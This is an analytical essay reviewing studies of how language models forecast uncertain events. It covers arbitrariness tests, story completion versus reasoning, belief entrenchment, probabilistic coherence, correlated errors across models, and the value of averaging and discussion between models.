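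Experience could correct misplaced trust, but feedback on forecasts comes slowly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed questions with assistants that were always right, right half the time or always wrong. Without feedback on their answers, people found assistants that had been helpful no more persuasive than those that had not. Someone who asks in October about a price on 31 December similarly gets no feedback for eleven weeks.

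People aren't very good at spotting accurate forecasts from the writing, either. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than 55,000 rationales that human forecasters wrote in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. Readers' ratings of the rationales had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts. Their correlation with length (measured as the square root of the word count) was 0.62, although length was essentially unrelated to accuracy. A language model was also used to detect 60 reasoning patterns in the same rationales, such as the use of base rates. A score based on these patterns had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy, equivalent to about 5% of the variation, and was better at flagging weak forecasters than at picking out the best. If readers reward length in AI rationales too, a model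 can get higher ratings just by writing more.

A persuasive AI assistant can improve people's forecasts even when its reasoning is flawed. In a forecasting experiment by Schoenegger with 991 participants, one assistant gave high-quality advice, while another was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Either assistant improved participants' accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. The experiment can't separate the effect of the assistants' explanations from that of their numbers.

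### When an estimate is arbitrary

It would be fair to call an estimate arbitrary if it moves as much under irrelevant changes as under relevant ones. The irrelevant changes could include reordering the paragraphs, adding a number from a slot machine or running the same prompt again. The relevant comparison is to remove or reverse a major driver:

arbitrariness ratio = typical movement under irrelevant changes / typical movement when a major driver changes

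Suppose removing the president's endorsement moves one model's forecast by 35 points and shuffling the paragraphs moves it by 5. The ratio of the second shift to the first is 0.14, so the forecast clearly depends on the evidence. If both changes move another model's forecast by 5 points, its ratio is 1, and no rationale can justify the forecast. Both shifts should be measured over repeated runs. A low ratio doesn't show that the forecast is sound, because a model can respond strongly to the right fact but give it far too much weight.

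An estimate can also be arbitrary from the reader's point of view if its rationale would fit 30% as well as 70%. One could test this by attaching different numbers to the same rationale and asking readers to pick the original. If they can't, the rationale doesn't explain the number. Repeated runs and changes to the evidence might still show that the model reaches the number consistently and for good reasons.

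A forecast can be usable even if its exact number is arbitrary. If a model's answers range from 58% to 66% when the paragraphs change order, its forecast of "somewhat more likely than not" is usable, but the choice of 62% over 60% is arbitrary.

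## Do the forecasts come from reasoning or from familiar stories?

Language models learn from text in which events tend to follow familiar patterns. For example, a scandal leads to a resignation, or a company whose managers sound cheerful does well. A model could therefore forecast either by working out what the evidence implies or by continuing the story that the briefing most resembles. Both methods would produce a plausible number and a fluent rationale. These hypotheses concern the model's behaviour, not whether it thinks as people do, and they predict different results when an experimenter changes the input.

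| Test | If the model reasons | If it completes a familiar story |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a decisive fact | The forecast moves a lot | It moves little if the text still sounds the same |
| Change only the tone | It hardly moves | It follows the tone |
| Add news | It moves in proportion to how much the news reveals | It moves with how well the news fits the story |
| Let the model think for longer, with no new evidence | Revisions have no predictable direction | They go further in the direction of the first impression |
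| Ask several related questions | The answers obey the rules of probability | A more detailed event can seem more likely |
| Ask which facts would change the forecast | The model names them | It names the usual considerations |

Disagreement between models can't decide between the two, because careful forecasters with different starting beliefs also disagree. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25:

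new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the event will happen / chance of the evidence if it won't)

Two models can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree because they started with different estimates. If one model gives a company a 20% chance of cutting its dividend and another gives it 60%, and both then read a report that is three times as likely to appear if a cut is coming, the first should move to 43% and the second to 82%. They would still be 39 points apart. Agreement doesn't show that models are reasoning well either, since they can make the same mistake, as three of them did when they extrapolated past stock returns.

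### Tone against the decisive fact

The most direct test reverses the decisive fact and the tone separately. In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) wrote fictional earnings announcements that kept a company's earnings per share fixed but put analysts' expectations slightly above or below them, so the company either missed or beat expectations. Revenue matched expectations, and there was no other news. Khaybullina independently made the commentary upbeat or gloomy and labeled it as opinion containing no additional facts. The share price had also either risen or fallen over the previous 20 days.

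Six small models chose between a positive and a negative market reaction in 384 scenarios. The score is the probability a model gave to the positive answer, divided by the total it gave to both answers. The table shows how many percentage points the score rose when each input changed from negative to positive. The last column shows how often the model was right when asked directly whether the company had beaten expectations; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

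| Model | Tone | Past returns | Earnings surprise | Recognises a beat or a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.02 | 1.24 | −0.15 | 55.2% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.22 | 1.01 | −0.10 | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.39 | 16.55 | −0.19 | 63.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6.46 | 6.27 | −0.08 | 51.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.01 | 20.77 | 6.57 | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.84 | 10.65 | 86.80 | 95.8% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B behaved much as the story hypothesis predicts. Its score moved 30 points with the tone and not at all with the earnings surprise. But it could barely tell whether earnings had beaten or missed expectations, so it may have failed at comparing the two numbers rather than at weighing the result. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini is better evidence for the hypothesis, because it usually recognised the surprise when asked, yet the tone moved its score almost seven times as much as the surprise did. Qwen2.5-7B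 did roughly what a reasoner should, although commentary that contained no facts still moved its score by ten points.

TinyLlama's small effects mean little, since swapping the letters A and B reversed its answer in 83% of scenarios. All six models had to answer without first writing out a comparison, and the largest has under 8 billion parameters, so the results can't show how often story completion happens in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. They do show that it can happen and that a slightly larger model can largely avoid it.

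Real news had a related effect in a control experiment by Lu and Zhang. Adding five balanced articles about a topic raised the average forecasts of three small systems by 3 to 7 points, as if coverage alone made an event more likely.

### Updating on real news

Real news is harder to use in such a test because nobody knows exactly how far a forecast should move. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used the crowd on Metaculus as the standard. They looked for new comments under forecasting questions, took each as a sign that something had happened, and searched the preceding week's news for the article that best matched the comment. This gave them 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. Six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters forecast each question twice, once as of its opening date and once as of the date of the news, with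 the headline added.

The models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed the same when the crowd's did, in only 22% to 35% of cases. With three possible results (up, down or no change), random guessing would be right a third of the time. Yuan and colleagues write that models "often track the correct update direction", but that description fits their second experiment better. There they asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the best model was right 49% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 44% when they added all the earlier news.

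The scale probably explains some of the poor results. The models rated likelihood from 1 to 10, while the crowd's forecast could move by a fraction of a point, and the researchers counted any movement. If the crowd went from 60% to 61% and a model stayed at 6 out of 10, the model was marked wrong. The crowd had also read far more than one headline, and some of its movement may reflect the passing of time.

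The researchers conclude that the models change their forecasts too little, but the sizes of the changes are hard to compare with the crowd's because the paper's formula rescales the crowd's forecasts so that complete certainty becomes 0.73. Comparing the models with each other is more useful. Three of the six were versions of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason at length, and each did better than the ordinary model it was paired with. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the crowd's direction 35% of the time with this training and 26% without it. Part of that gap could come from formatting, since Yuan and colleagues gave the lowest possible score to any answer in the wrong format.

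Other experiments, such as Jhang's with everyday scenes, show that models can change their answers a lot, but not whether they change them by the right amount.

### Revisions that can be predicted

A forecaster's revisions can be tested without knowing the right answer, because a rational forecaster can't predict which way she will next revise her forecast. Suppose she gives a bill a 50% chance of passing. A committee votes on it tomorrow and is equally likely to back it, which would raise her forecast to 80%, or reject it, which would lower it to 20%. Her forecast will change either way, but the average of the two possible forecasts is 50%, the same as today's. If she expected to be at 60% on average tomorrow, she would already have reason to say 60% now.

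Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to test the reasoning that models write before they answer. GPT-4o read each step and estimated how likely the text made the event seem. The researchers then fitted a line through many questions:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. It should be zero if revisions are unpredictable. A positive score means that high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. Here are two invented models that start from the same beliefs:

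| Starting belief | Model E ends at | Model F ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 30% |
| 40% | 38% | 30% |
| 60% | 62% | 50% |
| 80% | 84% | 90% |

Model E's changes are −4, −2, +2 and +4 points, and the slope is 0.14. Model F's changes are much larger (+10, −10, −10 and +10), but its slope is zero because the starting belief doesn't predict whether they are positive or negative.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, with three prompts each, on questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. All 18 scores were positive, 15 of them significantly, and they averaged 0.037 per reasoning step. At that rate, forecasts on two questions that began 50 points apart would be about 72 points apart after ten steps, with no new evidence. The average was 0.062 when the prompt told models to stick to their first view and 0.018 when it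 told them to think critically. When two copies of a model debated the question, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

We would expect this drift if the opening sentences set the plot and the rest of the reasoning followed it. But writers also often start tentatively and finish firmly, so a text can sound increasingly certain even if the forecast behind it was settled from the start. The drift could even improve forecasts if models begin too close to 50%. However, set-ups whose scores were further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, though weaker models might be both more entrenched and less accurate for other reasons.

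Errors in GPT-4o's readings are unlikely to have created the effect. If GPT-4o overestimates a starting belief by chance, its next reading will usually be lower, which pushes the slope below zero. The true scores may therefore be somewhat higher than the measured ones. But the experiment covers only a model's own reasoning, so it can't show whether models also stick to their first view when given new facts.

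### Forecasts that guarantee a loss

Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. A contract that pays $1 if the Democrats win is then worth 60 cents to her, and so is the same contract on the Republicans. A trader can sell her both for $1.20 and will pay out at most $1, so she loses at least 20 cents whoever wins.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses that very different forecasts can meet this standard. A forecaster who gives the Democrats a 95% chance and the Republicans 5% is coherent, and so is one who gives the reverse. Incoherence is a sign of a mistake, but a coherent forecaster may still have reasoned badly.

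The election example comes from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), in which Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested whether models followed ten rules of probability when related questions were asked in separate conversations. They counted only violations at least as serious as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%, when the two should total 100%. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, broke this rule about opposites in 58% of cases. It also gave noticeably different answers to two wordings of the same question in 56% of cases. Rewording a question caused nearly as many violations as negating it, so much of the incoherence looks like general instability rather than a specific failure of logic.

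More coherent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. This was especially true for a rule about conditional probabilities, where violations had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the same questions. But on questions generated from news articles, the correlation for the rule about opposites was negative (−0.36). The sample of models was small, and Paleka and colleagues point out that better models may be both more coherent and more accurate. When the researchers forced a model's forecasts to obey one rule, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

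Newer forecasters still break these rules. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tests GPT-5.1 with web search on questions from ForecastBench and on related questions that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote. The probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100% (an average squared error of 0.047). When exactly one of three or more outcomes had to happen, the total was typically off by 47 points. Models did far better in Prophet Arena, but there they gave all the probabilities for an event in a single answer.

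A model may give incoherent answers even if its beliefs are coherent. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) considers theories in which a judge has one coherent probability in mind but estimates it from a few mental samples. Suppose a model's underlying probability is 30% and each answer depends on ten random draws. Its answers will have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and its separate answers for the event and its opposite will typically add up to about 20 points more or less than 100%. In the paper's data, repeated answers varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale, as sampling predicts.

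If chance alone caused the incoherence, averaging ten independent runs would shrink violations by about 68%, or by 90% if measured as squares. When the researchers averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1, violations fell by only 42% for sets of outcomes whose probabilities should sum to 100%, and by 53% where one event implies another. Something more persistent than chance is therefore involved. One wording may suggest a familiar story that another doesn't, but the model also ran separate web searches for each question, so it may have had different evidence.

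In the repair that worked best, a second model read the forecasts and written reasoning for a group of related questions and revised the forecasts together. This cut violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. The reasoning therefore contained information that the forecasts did not, which is hard to explain if it was only a story written to fit them. Some of that information could have come from search results in the text rather than from inference. Coherence alone helped little. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, and an untrained model that made them perfectly coherent worsened it by 4%.

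### When an extra condition makes an event more likely

Adding a vivid detail to a story can make people think it more likely, even though the extra condition makes it less likely. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants read a description of a woman called Linda that made her sound like an activist. Many then judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. She can't be more likely to be both, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

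*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested the decision model Jev on two versions of a famous puzzle, 500 times each. Jev chose correctly every time in the original version and incorrectly every time in an edited version with the same logic. It was slightly more confident when it was wrong (about 95%) than when it was right (about 90%). Jev had probably learned the puzzle's answer without learning the rule behind it. The test used only one puzzle, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

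OpenAI's o1 made the opposite mistake in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025). Given an altered version of the Linda problem, it recognised the classic problem and solved that instead. It correctly explained why an added condition can't raise a probability, but this didn't answer the question. A model can therefore complete familiar reasoning in the same way as a familiar story, and a sound argument in a rationale doesn't prove that the argument fits the case.

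The same risk arises in forecasting when a scenario includes a plausible cause. "Oil passes $120 after a blockade" can sound more likely than "oil passes $120". Anyone asking a model about a detailed scenario can check for this by asking about the event alone in a separate conversation.

### Predicting one's own disagreements

A forecaster who has reasoned through a question should have some idea of what the answer depends on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the same model many times on one question. It defines a crux as an assumption that the forecasts disagree on and that could have changed their conclusions.

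Their main test used 59 games in March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano wrote nine forecasts per game from scouting reports gathered in advance, so no forecast could use news that was unavailable to the others. The same model read all the reports and predicted which questions the forecasts would disagree on. The researchers then compared the finished forecasts two at a time to find the actual disagreements. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted disagreement about whether free throws would be decisive. One actual disagreement was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

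To compare the two lists, another model grouped cruxes that the same evidence would settle. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists. For the baseline, the researchers kept the groups fixed and shuffled the labels for which list each crux came from. They repeated the test on 15 Metaculus questions and tried to find the cruxes from only one finished forecast.

| Source of the cruxes | Overlap with actual disagreements | Overlap after shuffling |
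|---|---|---|
| Basketball, predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball, one finished forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, predicted in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus, one finished forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted cruxes overlapped with the real ones less than the shuffled lists did. Shuffling shows the overlap one would expect if both lists came from the same pool of questions. This is a demanding standard, and falling below it doesn't mean the model did worse than guessing. It means that the model predicted a different kind of question from the ones its forecasts split on. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap by about a third, but only because the shuffled lists' overlap fell.

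The Metaculus comparison is less fair because the model that predicted the cruxes was given only the question, while the forecasts came from a different model that had searched the web. In the basketball test, three models whose parameters are public also scored below the baseline. A model was at most slightly better at predicting its own cruxes than another model's, so it seems to have had little special information about its own forecasts.

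A model that knows how basketball previews usually go might be expected to mention free throws, which fits the story hypothesis. But the test counts every disagreement equally, whether it moved the forecast by 1 point or 30, so a misread turnover count may have mattered very little. The test also had no human comparison, and people are poor at describing how much weight they give each factor too. A forecaster could reason well about each game without being able to predict where nine attempts would differ.

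*CruxBench* (2026) gives each model the same information about a prediction-market question and asks it to name cruxes, which are facts that could change the answer. The score depends on how far the market price moves when each fact becomes known. Reber and colleagues cite a score of 0.016 bits for the best model, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picks the time at random. For a market at 50%, that is a move of about 7 points instead of 5. The best model's cruxes were therefore somewhat informative, but only slightly more so than randomly chosen times.

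### Does accuracy require reasoning?

The best systems now roughly match professional forecasters on questions whose outcomes were unknown when the models were trained, so they can't be repeating remembered answers. One objection to the story explanation is that completing familiar stories couldn't predict new events this well.

New events often follow old patterns, so a model that knows how such stories usually end can score well without noticing what is unusual about a case. Suppose the usual outcome has a 70% chance in 95 out of 100 questions, but in the other five, a decisive detail in the briefing cuts that chance to 10%. A model that reasons carefully forecasts 70% or 10% as appropriate, and its expected Brier score is 0.204. A model that ignores the detail and always forecasts 70% has an expected score of 0.222. Chance could hide this small difference in a short tournament, even though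 the second model's forecasts are 60 percentage points too high on the five questions where careful reading mattered most.

A market price in the prompt makes accuracy even weaker evidence of reasoning, because a model can score well by staying close to that price. Accuracy is stronger evidence when there is no price to copy and the questions are hard enough that professionals gain an advantage from the details. A system probably has to use some of those details to keep up with professionals on such questions. This is evidence of reasoning in specialised systems that search for information and combine many forecasts, but weaker evidence of reasoning in a chatbot asked once.

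Reasoning and familiar stories can also work together, which fits the evidence better than either alone. A familiar pattern can supply the starting forecast, and reasoning can adjust it for the facts of the case, much as good human forecasters start from a base rate. Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts followed the earnings surprise but also shifted with the tone, while Phi-3.5-mini identified the surprise but barely adjusted for it. In the experiments by Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 settled on answers to easy questions almost at once but seemed to need its written steps for hard ones. The balance probably varies with the model, the question and how much room the prompt leaves for reasoning.

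Two models can make similar forecasts for different reasons. Suppose a briefing says the regulator has approved a merger, and one model gives the merger a 70% chance of going through while another gives it 60%. When the briefing says instead that the regulator has blocked it, the first model drops to 15% and the second to 57%. The original forecasts were only 10 points apart, even though the second model had hardly used the regulator's decision.

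## Does disagreement between models show how uncertain a question is?

Models given the same briefing can make very different forecasts, as they did in Prophet Arena, and yet make almost identical errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models read each question with its background and answered with only a probability. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, meaning that they tended to miss on the same questions in the same direction. Spiro concludes that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise". If so, asking a second model would add little, and agreement between models would mean almost nothing.

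### The outcome is part of both errors

Spiro calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). When an event happens, every forecast below 100% has a negative error, and when it doesn't, every forecast above 0% has a positive one. Any two forecasters' errors therefore have the same sign on almost every question, even if the forecasters reason very differently.

This alone creates a high correlation. For two forecasters with equally variable forecasts that are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, it is:

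error correlation = V(outcome) / [V(outcome) + V(forecast)]

Two forecasters who choose probabilities at random can have more strongly correlated errors than Spiro's three models. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If each forecaster's probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their variance is 0.04, and the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86.

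Real models have some skill, which makes the shared part smaller. Suppose two invented models give an average of 65% to events that happen and 35% to events that don't. Around those averages, their forecasts vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 points. They come out very close to Spiro's models:

| | Invented pair | Spiro's three models |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.161 to 0.183 |
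| Typical gap between two forecasts | 28 points | 25 to 29 points |
| Error correlation | 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.82 |

Spiro doesn't report how far apart the models' forecasts are, but this can be calculated from the published scores, average errors and correlations, because subtracting one model's error from another's cancels out the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. Two models' forecasts can typically be more than 25 points apart while their errors have a correlation of 0.77, because much of each error comes from the outcome, which is the same for both.

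The real models may well have more in common than the invented pair does, especially GPT-4o and Claude, whose correlation was the highest. But the 0.77 can't show how much. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The outcome is constant within each group, so it can't create a correlation there. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) defines error correlation between people and AI this way, with the true state of the world held fixed. It reports that the errors of people and language models are positively correlated on forecasting and social-science benchmarks. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

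Even this version doesn't isolate mistakes. Two ideal forecasters with the same information would always give the same probability, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 though neither had made a mistake.

Spiro compares the models' error correlation with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from a 2014 article by Mannes and colleagues, not from Metaculus forecasters answering the same 568 questions. On yes/no questions, Spiro's formula would probably give a much higher figure for people too. Without that calculation, we don't know whether the models' errors are any more alike than people's.

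The models' average errors are better evidence of a shared flaw. All three overestimated how often events would happen, Claude by 7 points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. The shared outcomes don't explain this, because a forecaster without this bias would have an average error near zero. Some of the models may also have known outcomes from training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three were correct and almost certain, and the average correlation excluding those questions was 0.78.

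### Do the models' errors spread to people?

In the second part of the study, Spiro looked for signs that Metaculus forecasters had begun to copy AI. Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and checked whether the crowd's forecast on each had moved toward the models' forecasts between October 2022 and February 2023.

The crowd tended to move towards the models, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models can both move towards the truth without either copying the other. The correlation also has a weakness similar to that of the 0.77, because the crowd's later movement and the models' distance from the crowd are both measured from the same crowd forecast. If that forecast was too high by chance, it would tend to fall, and the models would tend to be below it.

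After Spiro adjusted for movement towards the actual outcome, the remaining effect was small and not significant. When the models were 50 points above the crowd, it amounted to about 1 point of extra movement (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +3.7). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result is weak evidence against copying. Spiro also measured the effect using models run in 2025, which nobody could have consulted in February 2023.

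A third comparison covers five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models tended to overestimate the probability of events in the same areas (a correlation of 0.87). Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but the change between the two periods was not statistically significant (p = 0.92). Spiro suggests that models inherited human biases from their training data, which is plausible, but five areas are far too few to establish it. The earlier correlation could also arise partly because people and models were scored on the same outcomes. If unusually few of the 16 technology questions from before ChatGPT resolved "yes", both would appear to have overestimated the probability of events in technology.

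### Shared wrong answers

Exam questions with several wrong answers avoid the problem of the shared outcome, because two models can both be wrong without agreeing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models agreed when both were wrong in two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other set, which covers 349 models and mostly has ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

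Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and if an answer key contains a mistake, all the good models will make the same "error". These effects could also partly explain why accurate models agree more, since the questions they still get wrong include the trickiest ones and the incorrectly marked ones.

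This measure doesn't work for yes/no forecasts, where two wrong answers are always the same. It also isn't a correlation, though a later paper on discussion between models cites Kim and colleagues for the claim that language models' errors are more than 60% correlated. Kim and colleagues did calculate a correlation for a third task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. It was about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. But they subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings, so any quirks in that rating raise the correlation, much as the shared outcome does in Spiro's study.

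### When averaging helps

If models make partly different errors, averaging their forecasts should help. For squared errors, there is an exact rule:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their average. Suppose three models give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The average forecast is 0.5, and the spread is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3, or 0.06. Subtracting the spread from the average squared error gives the squared error of the average forecast, 0.31 − 0.06 = 0.25.

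The average forecast's squared error can never exceed the mean squared error of its members, but it can exceed that of the best member, as it does here. Greater spread doesn't necessarily make the average more accurate. If two models give 0.7 to an event that happens, their average has a squared error of 0.09. Adding a third model that gives 0.1 increases the spread from 0 to 0.08, but the average falls to 0.5 and its squared error rises to 0.25.

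This rule allows a check of Spiro's claim that consulting all three models is only slightly more informative than consulting one. The models' Brier scores average 0.175, and the gaps between their forecasts imply a spread of about 0.026. A simple average of the three would therefore have scored about 0.150, better than Claude, the best of them, at 0.161. With endlessly many models like the invented pair, averaging would lower the score only from 0.163 to 0.123, because the rest comes from what none of them can foresee. The first three would deliver two-thirds of that improvement. A high error correlation can therefore mean that little improvement is possible, and not that the models are copies of one another. (The Metaculus crowd, with a score of 0.084, was still far ahead.)

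A model can improve a forecast that is better than its own. Suppose a market gives 50% to each of ten events, and a model gives each either 90% or 10% and is on the right side of 50% for six of them. The market's Brier score is 0.25 and the model's is 0.33, but moving the market's forecasts a quarter of the way towards the model's, to 60% or 40%, gives a score of 0.24. If the model were on the right side only five times, it would disagree with the market just as much, but moving towards its forecasts would not improve the market's score.

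Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general rule for how far to move. If d is the model's forecast minus the existing one, and e is the existing forecast minus the outcome, then:

best weight on the model = −average of (d × e) / average of d²

To be useful, a model therefore has to differ from the existing forecast in the direction that corrects that forecast's errors. The size of the disagreement, d², doesn't determine whether the model is useful. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 resolved questions with four models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and Meta's Llama family. The models got no news and didn't see the existing forecast, which came from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. After adjustment for calibration, the best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecasts' score. Combining the models' forecasts with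 the existing ones still improved the score by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

When the models saw the existing forecast first, they could contribute only about half as much. The market prices in Prophet Arena's briefings probably also reduced what the models could contribute.

### Choosing a team of models

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, 2026) asked which models to combine when a user is limited to five forecasts per question. They used 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The candidates were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained to forecast. All five models received evidence gathered in advance.

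Of the 101 possible combinations, the best had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. To measure how much each model mattered, the researchers found the best combination that excluded it and compared the scores. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although Grok was only the third-best forecaster on its own. Excluding the specially trained model lowered the score by 0.6 points, and excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. GPT-5 and Gemini made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other.

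Aitchison and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the forecasts directly, without the outcomes, which avoids the problem in Spiro's correlation. But the effects are small: a gain of 1.7 points is about what a forecaster would get by giving 81% instead of 80% to an event that happens. The researchers also chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, which favours whichever combination was lucky, and they give no confidence intervals. They work at Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems. Their advice to mix models is sensible, but a different set of questions might well favour a model other than Grok.

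### Letting models discuss

Models can also exchange reasons before making a final forecast. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* that this helps only if the exchange gives them new information. They ran three copies of GPT-5.4 mini on 375 questions from Polymarket, with up to 30 documents per question. All three copies received the most relevant half of the documents, and the researchers divided the rest among them. Each copy made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and then made a second forecast.

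| Set-up | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Divided documents, with discussion | 0.178 |
| Every copy has every document, with discussion | 0.193 |
| Divided documents, no discussion | 0.206 |
| Divided documents, copies exchange numbers but no reasons | 0.211 |

The benefit of dividing the documents is uncertain. When Li and colleagues ran the first set-up three times, its score averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the 0.178 was a good run and the 0.193 is within the normal range. The evidence that discussion helps is somewhat stronger, because discussion also improved the average score with two other models, from 0.184 to 0.163 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 0.209 to 0.204 for Llama 4 Scout.

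Some of the questions hardly required forecasting, because the documents only had to predate a question's official resolution, and the answer could already be public by then. One question was whether investors would commit more than $1.8 billion to a sale of the cryptocurrency MegaETH. The copies first gave 86%, 12% and 3%. The second had a Polymarket page showing that the answer was no, and the third had the final total of about $1.39 billion. The discussion spread this known answer, and afterwards all three copies gave between 8% and 11%.

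Agreement between copies is also less informative after they discuss a question, because their forecasts aren't independent opinions. Discussion removed 73% of the variance between their forecasts in the main set-up, and at least 90% when all the copies had the same documents.

### Does a wide spread warn of a large error?

Disagreement between models sets a minimum for their average error, but agreement doesn't guarantee that the error is small. Under the averaging rule, the models' average squared error must be at least as large as the spread of their forecasts, because the squared error of the average forecast can't be below zero. If three models give 20%, 50% and 80%, their average squared error will be at least 0.06 whether or not the event happens, so anyone who picks one of them at random should expect a squared error at least that large. Three models that all give 80% have a spread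 of zero, but each has a squared error of 0.64 if the event doesn't happen.

A similar rule separates disagreement from uncertainty. The variance of a yes/no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. If we take the average forecast as the probability, that variance has two parts:

variance at the average forecast = average of p(1 − p) across models + spread

For forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80%, the total uncertainty is 0.25. Disagreement accounts for 0.06 of this, less than a quarter, and the other 0.19 is the average uncertainty that the models express in their own forecasts. For a coin toss, every model should forecast 50%, so the spread is zero even though the outcome is as uncertain as it can be. On the MegaETH question, however, the forecasts ranged from 3% to 86%, even though anyone with the right document knew the answer.

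Disagreement should be a better warning of error on questions that already have an answer than on forecasts, because no model knows the outcome of a future event. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes having a second model read the first model's answer and measuring how unexpected the words are to the second model. High values flag likely errors, including those the first model makes with full confidence. This can work because the second model may know the right answer.

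*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) is the most detailed test on forecasts. Seven AI "advisors", each with its own approach to investing, forecast the returns of 232 assets, mostly shares, over about three months. They issued four rounds of forecasts for each asset between April and July 2026, which gives 928 outcomes. Ramdowar sorted the outcomes into four groups by how much the advisors disagreed and compared the error of their average forecast with the error of predicting no change in price.

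| Disagreement | Average error of the advisors | Average error of predicting no change | Expected price swing from past volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.3 points | 9.9 points | 14.3 points |
| Second quarter | 13.1 points | 13.1 points | 16.9 points |
| Third quarter | 16.1 points | 15.8 points | 21.2 points |
| Highest quarter | 21.1 points | 21.2 points | 30.0 points |

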